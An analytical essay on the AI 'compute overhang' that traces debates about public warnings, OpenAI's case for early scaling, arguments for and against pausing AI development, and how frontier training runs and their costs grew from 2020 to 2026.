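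The laboratories could have agreed on how to test a much larger model before releasing it, or on what would make them stop. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it. OpenAI could keep that promise only if it recognised that the rival was close. A shared view of how quickly a company could scale up would have helped OpenAI recognise this, although it would still have had to trust the rival.

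### Why it was hard to discuss

In August 2020 a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Vaniver, who had previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that any answer needed a baseline, because a world without OpenAI could be one in which its researchers had vanished or one in which they were doing the same work elsewhere.

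Vaniver's main difficulty was that people speak in public both to work out what is true and to get others to act, and these purposes are hard to separate. Someone who thinks OpenAI is making the world less safe may choose the argument most likely to change the company's behaviour, even if a blunter one would settle the question faster. Readers who suspect this will discount the argument. The best-informed people also tend to be close to OpenAI and careful about what they say. It is much harder to publish the names of three OpenAI researchers who are increasing the risk than to name three who are reducing it.

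A researcher who wants a government to act on a warning that a jump is months away has an incentive to sound more certain than the evidence allows, while one who fears encouraging Google has an incentive to sound less certain. Both incentives make it harder for others to tell how large the overhang is. Jones's post avoided some of this problem because readers can check its multiplication without knowing Jones's motives.

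The effects of a public warning are also hard to predict, because indirect effects can outweigh direct ones. Vaniver imagined that OpenAI succeeds in building beneficial AI, that DeepMind would have failed, and that OpenAI exists only because people were worried about DeepMind. DeepMind's direct effect would then be bad, but its total effect would be good.

Finally, Vaniver thought a verdict on a whole organisation combines too many questions, and preferred to judge particular policies, such as whether to give everybody access to AI. A warning about an overhang can also be specific. A proposal such as "No company should train a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 without outside tests" is much easier to argue about than whether OpenAI is good for the world.

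### Persuading a regulator and an investor

A warning has to be believed to be useful, and most of what makes Jones's argument alarming also makes it a good investment pitch. To persuade a regulator, a writer has to show that a much bigger model is affordable, would probably work and would be powerful, which are the same points an investor needs to hear. The investor can then simply fund the model, while the regulator still has to be convinced that it would be dangerous, find the legal authority to act and probably get other governments to agree.

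Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), the earlier criticism that Vaniver was discussing, argues that a previous warning about AI backfired even though people believed it and acted on it. In Hoffman's telling, some good people warned that humanity might build a superintelligent AI before learning how to give it the right goals. Other good people listened and gave money to OpenAI, which Hoffman thought was making the problem worse.

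Hoffman's story simplifies how OpenAI began, and the company also employed safety researchers whose work the critics valued. A participant in the 2020 discussion thought that Elon Musk's success in making AI risk respectable was probably tied to OpenAI's existence, so the world would get "both or neither". Another argued that authority figures needed to talk about long-term outcomes, and that to be an authority figure "you need a shiny demo". If so, the people building the models are best able to make a warning credible.

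But investors and regulators did not start with the same information. Google's executives could already judge GPT-3 and had an obvious financial reason to. A civil servant had much less reason to read a paper on language models, and probably nobody nearby who could explain it. Regulators might therefore learn far more than Google from a clear public argument. This is the best reply to the worry about persuasion, but it holds only if the argument reaches regulators, and neither LessWrong nor Hacker News was a very promising way to reach them.

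False alarms also do harm. Nonlinear's list of hazards includes "idea inoculation", in which a poor presentation of a risk makes people dismiss it later. Jones's post spoke of "timelines measured in months", and nine months later Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'". A minister who had set aside a week for the post in 2020 might not have listened to the next warning.

### Preparedness minus hazard

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, suggested a simple way to compare these effects in 2018. On the assumption that only the chance of human survival matters, the value of a public statement is

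V = ΔI − ΔIH

where ΔI is the gain in survival from being better prepared and ΔIH is the added risk from people who would misuse the information. Turchin concluded that people should discuss risks openly while leaving out technical details. Defenders need a full list of dangers, he reasoned, whereas an attacker needs the technical knowledge for only one.

That advice doesn't fit an overhang very well. Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, objected that most of the danger may lie in the general idea, since the first insight can be harder to reach than everything that follows. Jones's post had almost no technical details to leave out. The people who might misuse it worked for ordinary companies, some of which might also use it to prepare.

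Turchin's two terms are easier to examine if they are written out for this case. Let q be the chance of a sudden jump without the warning, H the harm it would do to an unprepared world, a the chance that the warning adds, and r the fraction of the harm that preparation prevents. Silence has an expected harm of q × H, and a warning has an expected harm of (q + a) × (1 − r) × H. The difference is the value of the warning:

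V = H × [q × r − a × (1 − r)]

A warning does more good than harm if r > a ÷ (q + a). H does not appear in this condition because it multiplies both the benefit and the harm of a warning. If a larger overhang makes the jump twice as harmful, preparation is worth twice as much, and so is avoiding the extra risk. An enormous overhang is therefore a good reason to think hard about whether to publish, but it doesn't determine the answer.

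For illustration, take the made-up figure from the case for silence, in which one essay raises the chance of a great leap by 0.35 percentage points:

| Chance of a jump without the warning | Share of the harm the warning must prevent |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 0.7% |

A warning needs to do only a little good to be worthwhile if a jump is very likely anyway, but it has to be very effective if a jump is unlikely. Size can still matter indirectly, because a bigger overhang is more tempting to exploit, which might raise both q and a. A more violent jump might also be harder to prepare for, which would lower r.

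Turchin's formula gives no way to estimate how many people will hear a warning, who will believe it or what they will do. It also leaves out how soon somebody else would make the same argument. If that would happen within a month, publishing now changes very little, for good or ill. Nonlinear's summaries call this "counterfactual rarity" and combine it with potency, the size of the information's possible effect. They suggest controlling potent information itself if it is rare, and controlling what people do with it if it is easy to come by. Jones's arithmetic seems potent but easy to come by, which favours rules for large training runs over silence.

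Lewis prefers to tell the people who can act before telling the public, partly because publication is irreversible and a writer can still publish later. For an overhang, a private meeting of the few laboratories able to afford a giant model might even have produced better common knowledge than a public post, since each laboratory would have seen which others attended. But the meeting might also have started the race, and Jones probably couldn't have arranged one.

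## The argument for using up the overhang early

The cases for silence and for warning share the assumption that persuading a company to train a much larger model would do harm. Some people reject this because they think companies will scale up language models sooner or later, and that the world is safer if they do it early. If so, a post like Jones's that prompts a company to scale up does no harm and may even help, and the main reason for silence disappears.

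### "Unexploded uranium"

An early version of this argument appeared in August 2020, in the LessWrong debate about OpenAI in which Vaniver asked for a baseline. One participant addressed only how OpenAI's demonstrations of scaled-up models affected safety, not whether OpenAI was good for the world. The participant compared models that a company could scale up for much less than tens of billions of dollars to "unexploded uranium sitting around", and said OpenAI was refining it in microgram quantities. They thought the worst outcome would be for researchers to solve all the hard problems of AI and leave only the scaling for last.

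For example, suppose a dangerous system needs ten new ideas and a thousand times GPT-3's training compute. If companies scale up first, each new idea makes a large and familiar model somewhat better. If researchers find the ideas first and test them only on small models, a single company could then build the dangerous system in one training run, just by buying enough compute. The participant accepted that early scaling might bring AGI slightly sooner, but thought people could more easily see what was coming, because further progress would take research as well as money.

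Someone else argued that using as much compute as possible now would leave fewer surprises later. Another participant asked what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI while scaling up. Early scaling smooths later progress only if returns diminish before AGI, and so far they hadn't. The first speaker agreed, but thought OpenAI was unlikely to be the first to build AGI. That doesn't really answer the objection, since the scale-up would be just as dangerous if a rival copied OpenAI and built AGI first.

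The objection is even more serious for the jump Jones described. A company that trained a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 in one go would use up much of the spending overhang, but only by making the kind of jump that early scaling is meant to avoid. The argument therefore supports encouraging companies to scale up in steps, and supports encouraging a 100-fold jump only if a model that size would be harmless. In hindsight it probably would have been, since Meta gave away such a model, Llama 3.1, in 2024, but nobody could have shown this in 2020.

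Participants also disagreed about how much time alignment research would lose if scaling happened early. One thought other companies would get to the same models "one paper at a time", a handful of years later at most, and that this delay was too short to make much difference to the research. Gwern Branwen replied that a handful of years was a large part of the time many forecasters thought remained, and that companies could ignore an obvious method for a long time. By Branwen's account, the cost of the computing for a breakthrough in image recognition had to fall to about $1,000 before any researchers bothered to try it.

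### OpenAI's statements of 2023

In early 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to adapt. OpenAI's strategy was to release weaker systems first and learn from how people used them.

LessWrong readers picked out a passage in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* that sorts possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful systems is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought an early AGI and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. They expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

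One reader was puzzled by this, reasoning that if AGI came very soon, companies would be using much less compute than they could, so the overhang would be large. Another reader thought Altman meant that after a ten-year delay, computers would be so much better that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The two readers were using different senses of "overhang". An early AGI keeps the hardware overhang small because chips have had less time to improve. But it can leave a large spending overhang, since a company might build its first AGI on a modest budget and then multiply the budget by 100. An early AGI would lead to a slow takeoff only if companies were already spending close to their limit.

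*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument at greater length. Its reasoning is that time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some now to have more later. The paper includes the caveat that the gains from a slower takeoff have to outweigh the loss of time overall. If early scaling brings AGI forward by five years and stretches the takeoff by one, that extra year has to be worth more than the five lost ones.

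In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that stopping the development of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They said the cost of building it was falling every year and more groups were trying, so a ban would need something like global surveillance. The usual overhang objection to a pause also rests on falling costs. Chips and methods keep improving while companies are barred from training larger models, so they can jump ahead when the pause ends.

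OpenAI was open to some limits. *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of their training compute, and *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a yearly limit on growth in capability. But such a limit still builds up an overhang if the available compute grows faster than the limit allows, though more slowly than a complete stop would.

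### How critics answered

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was wary of OpenAI's promises. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* suspected that the overhang argument was a "post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman wanted to do anyway. The commenter thought short timelines might help coordination, but only if companies were seriously trying to coordinate. The commenter also thought ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race. Another reader doubted that short timelines had much to do with OpenAI's strategy, because its GPT-4 paper described delaying the release to reduce acceleration.

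A third commenter pointed out that Altman was raising money to manufacture AI chips. This would increase the world's supply of compute, which seems at odds with worrying about a compute overhang. A defender could answer that chips don't add to an overhang if they go straight into training runs. But the same is true of chips that companies buy ten years later. If companies always use the chips they have, waiting doesn't create an overhang, and OpenAI loses this reason for wanting AGI early. The objection therefore seriously weakens OpenAI's argument, whatever Altman's motives were.

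In another LessWrong exchange, a critic of OpenAI used much the same comparison as the 2020 debate to reach the opposite conclusion. The critic argued that progress, especially when companies publish and promote it, leaves "more digital fissile material lying around". Before large models took off, nobody knew much about how to train them efficiently across thousands of chips, and few chips were suitable. The critic would have preferred to leave those barriers in place, and argued that OpenAI's success had led chipmakers to design products for large models, which would make every later jump easier.

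The person defending OpenAI's reasoning replied that a company that stops on its own slows progress only slightly and leaves the overhang for someone else to use. They accepted that adequate regulation would slow everyone, but thought it very unlikely. The argument is therefore a reasonable defence of one company's decision to stay in the race, but a much weaker objection to a rule that binds every company.

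### A two-year pause in numbers

The overhang objection to a pause depends on compute continuing to grow during the pause. Suppose the compute available for training doubles every six months, as the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and keeps doubling through a two-year pause. At the end, companies have 2^4 = 16 times as much compute as when they stopped, so they make one 16-fold jump instead of four separate doublings.

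Suppose also that each doubling would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe today, and that safety work cuts this risk by 40% every six months. This is close to the rate in Gan's main scenario. If companies double their compute at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, the total risk is about

5% × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + 0.13) ≈ 6.5%

If they pause and make all four doublings at month 24, it is

4 × 5% × 0.13 ≈ 2.6%

The pause more than halves the risk, even though the whole overhang closes in a day. But this assumes that safety work continues at full speed, and that a 16-fold jump is no more dangerous than four doublings made at the same level of safety knowledge. Changing either assumption can reverse the result:

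| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No pause | 6.5% |
| Pause, then an immediate jump | 2.6% |
| The same, but the jump is three times as dangerous as its four parts | 7.8% |
| The same as the second row, but safety work runs at half speed | 7.2% |
| The same as the second row, but safety work makes no progress | 20% |
| Pause with full-speed safety work, then a doubling every six months | 0.8% |

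A large jump in capability might be more dangerous than the same progress in smaller steps, because nobody gets to learn from the models in between. Safety work might also slow down during a pause because researchers would have no new models to study. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But researchers could still study the models that existed when the pause began, probably with more compute.

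The last row shows how much depends on whether companies catch up at all. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists, among the main questions about a pause, whether a laboratory would return to where it would have been or only resume its old rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect a gradual recovery. Investors tend to pay for a somewhat larger model and see how much it earns before deciding on the next one, and larger projects take longer. But progress also comes from sources other than compute. According to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, the cost of a given level of intelligence has been falling about 40-fold a year, though a strict pause would also stop some of the work behind that.

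Besides the "step hazard" of training a more capable model, Gan's full model includes a "state hazard", which the example leaves out. The state hazard accumulates every month that people use a model of a given capability. Going slower gives researchers more time before each step, but it also means more months of exposure. If all the danger came from a constant state hazard, and safety knowledge simply grew with time, slowing down would increase the total risk.

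In Gan's main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research stretches this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1%. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan's assumptions favour delay. Gan assumes that safety research progresses at the same rate however capable the models are, and that each unit of progress carries the same risk in a sudden jump as in a slow climb. The model does capture part of the overhang effect, because compute keeps accumulating, so laboratories that halve the share of compute they devote to research finish only about four months later.

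### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually led to jumps, there should be examples from other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them and reported the results in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023. He went through several hundred graphs, mostly from a database of 135 cost and production records and 21 case studies of possible sudden progress. He was looking for a steady trend that an outside event interrupted while an important input kept improving, followed by rapid growth back to the trend. He concluded that there were no such examples.

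The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted progress in 1939, and the record rose only once more, in 1947, before a jet-powered car broke it in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after the 1963 record, but progress stopped again before they had quite returned to the old trend. Few people were spending much money on fast cars, so engineers might have used jet engines sooner in a more valuable technology.

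Heninger found better-looking curves for optical cables and particle accelerators, but he ruled them out because technical difficulties had caused the pauses. One generation of optical cable needed three design changes at once, so it arrived late and brought unusually fast growth. That cable is a poor precedent for a government ban but quite a good one for the uranium argument, which is about what happens when researchers solve a hard problem after everything else is ready. Heninger's search is therefore stronger evidence against the pause objection than against the version from 2020.

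He also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He could not find good data on production costs. Industrial methods improved during the ban, yet Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Advocates of looser nuclear regulation hope to cut construction costs by a factor of 10. If they expected progress to catch up with the 1960s trend, they would hope for a factor of about a million.

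Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their temporary halt on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and it reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Fast cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, but AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so chips would probably improve more slowly during an AI pause.

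One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back mainly by compute, which will keep getting cheaper. The objection is fair, and Heninger still thought an overhang was plausible. But since his search found almost no other technology that caught up, someone who opposes a pause on these grounds needs to explain why AI would.

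### The debates of 2025 and 2026

A ban can also be designed to stop the overhang from building up. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI that would cover its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Companies would have much less overhang to exploit after such a ban ended, but it would be far harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs.

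By 2026 some of the people who had argued against stopping were asking for ways to slow down. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI helped to word. Altman said that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. In 2023 he had wanted an early AGI partly to get a slower takeoff, so his aim had changed less than his plan for achieving it. The main objections in Axios's account are the money at stake and the fear of losing to China, not overhang.

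The letter's supporters were also careful about the word "pause". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised it for distinguishing pacing from a pause or shutdown, and for asking for the means to intervene later rather than for intervention now. Pacing partly answers the overhang objection, because researchers keep getting new models to study and companies don't have to catch up in one jump.

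OpenAI soon provided some evidence of how a restriction affects chip use. In August 2026, it moved its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, into more secure computing environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the compute devoted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but that other models' increased use offset about 85% of the drop. This evidence covers only one company over one week, but it weakens Heninger's suggestion that a pause would reduce demand for chips, at least if the pause covers only the most advanced models. A company that can move its chips to other work in a week could probably move them back as quickly.

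Overhang came up in longer discussions of how a pause might go wrong. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive, who would lose years of possible medical progress if AGI were delayed. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, since safety work may progress fastest once researchers have the system to study. He warns that an earlier pause could end with a large overhang of compute or algorithms and explosive progress. A critic replied on LessWrong that this would be a failed pause, because a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and would last until there was a consensus on safety.

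The critic's version would be hard for any government to carry out. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, discusses this difficulty in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but inspectors would find work on them much harder to monitor than large data centres.

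Carlsmith lists overhangs as one way restraint could do harm, but he still wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI down. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, and could tighten the limits as algorithms improve.

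## How training runs grew from 2020 to 2026

Arguments about pauses mostly concern jumps that nobody has seen yet. Jones made a specific forecast that GPT-3 would prompt projects 100 times larger at "Google, Facebook and the like", within 18 months on the most generous reading. Companies later trained models 100 times larger than GPT-3, and then 1,000 times larger, but they reached the first mark more than a year later than forecast, and in steps rather than in one jump.

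### The largest runs

The training compute figures in this table come from Epoch AI, except for GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI has published none. The trend column shows how large a run would have been if training compute had grown 4.5-fold a year since GPT-3.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Multiple on trend | Rough cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 | $5–12 million |
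| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 | 8 | $3.5 million |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2 | 10 | $2.6 million |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | 16 | $10 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | 67 | $86 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 | 200 | $200 million |
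| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1,100 | 1,200 | $490 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 | 2,200 | $690 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | perhaps 0.8–1.6 × 10^27 | 2,500–5,000 | 12,000 | $650–860 million |

The costs for runs after GPT-3 are rough estimates of the price of renting the chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At $1.50 per chip per hour, that comes to about $86 million. The figures for the other runs from 2021 to 2023 use the same price per operation, though Google's own chips may have cost it more or less. As a check, that price puts Meta's copy of GPT-3 at $1.8 million, close to Rethink Priorities' estimate of $1.7 million. The Grok figures assume that Nvidia's later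 H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

Astra's training compute is harder to estimate. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip averaged 10^15 operations a second for three months, the run took about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice that if the chips used lower-precision arithmetic. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

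Even the published estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI expects those it labels "confident" to be within a factor of three of the truth, and those it labels "likely" to be within a factor of ten. Its estimates also change. It has put Grok 3 at both 4.6 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 at both 6.4 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Given this uncertainty, GPT-4 may have been the first model trained with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute, instead of Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

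Jones's deadline passed too early for this to matter. At the end of January 2022, nobody had come close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. The largest run in Epoch AI's data with a plausible figure was ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from the Chinese company Baidu, at about three times GPT-3. The data also lists Google's FLAN at six times GPT-3, but Google made FLAN from the same family of models as LaMDA, which has the same number of parameters and less than a fifth of the compute listed for FLAN.

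GPT-4 came out 32 months after Jones's post. Google released a model of the predicted size, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 40 months after the post, and Meta released one in July 2024, after four years. xAI, which did not exist when Jones wrote, was the first company to pass 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3 as the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked four weeks before Grok 3 came out.

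### Overhang or trend

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the time needed for each of Jones's jumps is

ln(100) ÷ ln(4.5) ≈ 3.1 years

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4.5) ≈ 4.6 years

Gemini 1.0 Ultra arrived 3.5 years after GPT-3, and Grok 3 after 4.7 years. GPT-4 is almost exactly on the line, and it stays there if the comparison uses the dates when training ended. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and, by Cottier's estimate, GPT-3 in October 2019, which is also a gap of about 2.8 years.

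Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. At that rate, 100-fold growth takes 2.9 years. Jones had assumed that the existing trend was a doubling every 3.5 months, so compute grew more slowly than that trend rather than jumping above it.

If the overhang had been released suddenly, at least one company, and probably two or three, would have trained a model with around 3 × 10^25 FLOP by early 2022, about ten times the trend. Growth would then have slowed sharply, because another 100-fold jump at 2020 prices would have cost about $100 billion. Instead, growth was slow for nearly two years, and the largest runs stayed below the trend until GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

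After the post, the closest thing to a sudden release of the overhang came between PaLM and GPT-4, when the largest training run grew eightfold in 11 months. At the trend rate, it would have grown fourfold. But the largest runs had fallen below the trend, and GPT-4 only brought them back to it.

A better example came earlier. Epoch AI finds that compute for the largest language models grew unusually fast until about mid-2020, when it caught up with the largest runs in other areas of AI. Growth then slowed to about fivefold a year. Much of the catching up happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training compute differed by a factor of about 160. But other companies trained models between those two sizes. Google's T5 used 17 times GPT-2's compute, and its chatbot Meena, from January 2020, used nearly 60 times as much. GPT-3 used only about three times Meena's compute. This history fits quite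 well with Branwen's description of GPT-3 as using up the overhang within a modest research budget.

It would be a mistake to conclude that there was no spending overhang at all. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, while their compute has risen fivefold. Measured in doublings, more spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth:

ln(3.5) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.78

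The rest came from cheaper computing. Young companies such as OpenAI have recently increased their revenue about as quickly as that, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whose budgets Jones added up, have grown much more slowly. The largest runs now cost companies like these a much bigger share of their income than in 2020. Jones was right that they could afford to spend much more than they were spending, but they took about five years to close the gap, and each run gave everyone some evidence about the next.

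The trend may now be weakening. On trend, the largest run by September 2026 would have been about 12,000 times the size of GPT-3, several times larger than the guess for Astra. Developers have become more secretive, so a run larger than Astra may have gone unnoticed. But the supply of chips is a reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the capacity of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, the run's share of that new capacity doubles every year, which can't continue for long.

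### What the runs cost

Jones expected a 100-fold larger model to cost "$1bn or more". That was several times too high, because companies waited for cheaper chips. Training with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have cost about $130 million at the rental price used for GPT-4, and about $45 million on H100s.

Anthropic's training costs were similar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI's estimates of that model's training compute range from 86 to 115 times GPT-3's. By mid-2024, a company could train a model of the size that had worried Jones for less than a tenth of the sum he had budgeted.

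The 1,000-fold jump also cost less than $1 billion, at roughly $490 million for Grok 3. By the estimates used here, a petaflop/s-day cost about $350 for GPT-4 and $120 for Grok 3, both between Jones's two prices of $1,000 and $25. Cotra had expected about $23 by 2025, so her price forecast was too optimistic, though her spending forecast held up well. The first run costing about $1 billion seems to have happened in 2025 or 2026, much closer to her schedule than to Jones's.

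A company has to raise more than these figures. Grok 3 needed around 100,000 chips in one place, which probably cost about $4 billion with servers and networking. xAI could use them for other work afterwards, so only part of that sum counts towards the cost of Grok 3. But a company without $4 billion could not simply have rented such a cluster for three months. Failed runs, experiments and salaries add to the total. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost over $100 million.

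Capital spending has grown much more than Jones's argument required. Jones put it at about $20 billion a year for each of three companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $22 billion in 2020 and $91 billion in 2025. Epoch AI put the cost of a single data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana at $35 billion, more than Alphabet's total capital spending in 2020. By 2026 the industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

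Most of this money does not go into giant training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. So there is still a spending overhang in Jones's sense, but it is smaller. By Cottier's estimate, GPT-3 cost about 1/1,700 of the $20 billion that Jones attributed to a typical company. A training run costing $500 million in 2025 was about 1/180 of Alphabet's capital spending that year.

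### Whether abilities jumped

Steady growth in compute doesn't guarantee steady growth in ability, because a small increase in size could, in principle, push a model past some threshold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered this possibility in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and chose to plan on the assumption of "approximate continuity". They expect no large jumps in *general* ability relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. Their assumption still allows for sudden gains on particular tasks, and for uneven progress from month to month, since AI might speed up the research itself.

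The averages mostly support them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose steadily by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Progress sped up without a single leap, but there were smaller jumps. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points higher than o1-mini, released three months earlier, which is as much as models without reasoning training gained in a year.

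Individual tests can make progress look much more dramatic. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored around the bottom 10% of people taking a simulated bar exam, and that GPT-4 scored around the top 10%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the same two models scored 70.0% and 86.4%. The bar-exam ranking exaggerates the improvement because many candidates have similar marks, so a moderate rise in the mark (from 213 to 298 out of 400) moves a model past most of them.

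*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives another example. In early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on a set of difficult science questions, but two years later the best models outscored people with PhD-level training. Progress would have looked sudden to anyone following only that test.

Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best candidate for a jump in capability caused partly by size. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as a step above its Opus models, and it scored well above the previous trend on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored back on that trend, which suggests that Mythos was ahead mainly because it was a bigger kind of model. But Mythos was only months ahead of the trend, while a 100-fold jump would have put a model about three years ahead.

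The small steps help explain why nobody saw the jump Jones feared. By the time Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed 100 times GPT-3's training compute, people had already used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it surprised few of them. If Google had gone straight from something like GPT-3 to Gemini, the same abilities would have come as a shock. The gradual progress is reassuring about how the overhang closed, but it doesn't show that a single large jump would have been harmless.

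### More than size

Jones's forecast was based on making the same kind of model larger. That explained only part of the progress, and much less of it after 2024.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* separates three sources of improvement. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year. Improvements after the main training, such as better prompting and the use of tools, added a further factor of about three, though this last figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together they give

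4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40

so each year's models were as good as if developers had used about 40 times the compute with no other improvements. On these figures, actual growth in compute provided only about 40% of the progress, measured in doublings.

This makes "1,000 times GPT-3" ambiguous. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they were worth a factor of about 22 by the time of GPT-4. GPT-4 then had the equivalent of

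67 × 22 ≈ 1,500

times GPT-3's training compute. So a company that spent billions in 2020 on a 1,000-fold run with the methods of the time would perhaps have got something like GPT-4, probably without much of its skill at following instructions. The estimate is rough, since some improvements help large models more than small ones, and Chinchilla's better balance of size and text makes up part of the gain. But it gives some idea of what the overhang contained.

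Developers also began using more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. According to Epoch AI, developers had until recently used about 100 times more compute on pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, than on everything afterwards. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute productively after pretraining. OpenAI used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was the stronger model, because extra reinforcement learning improved results more per unit of compute than a bigger base model would have. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which training FLOP counts don't include.

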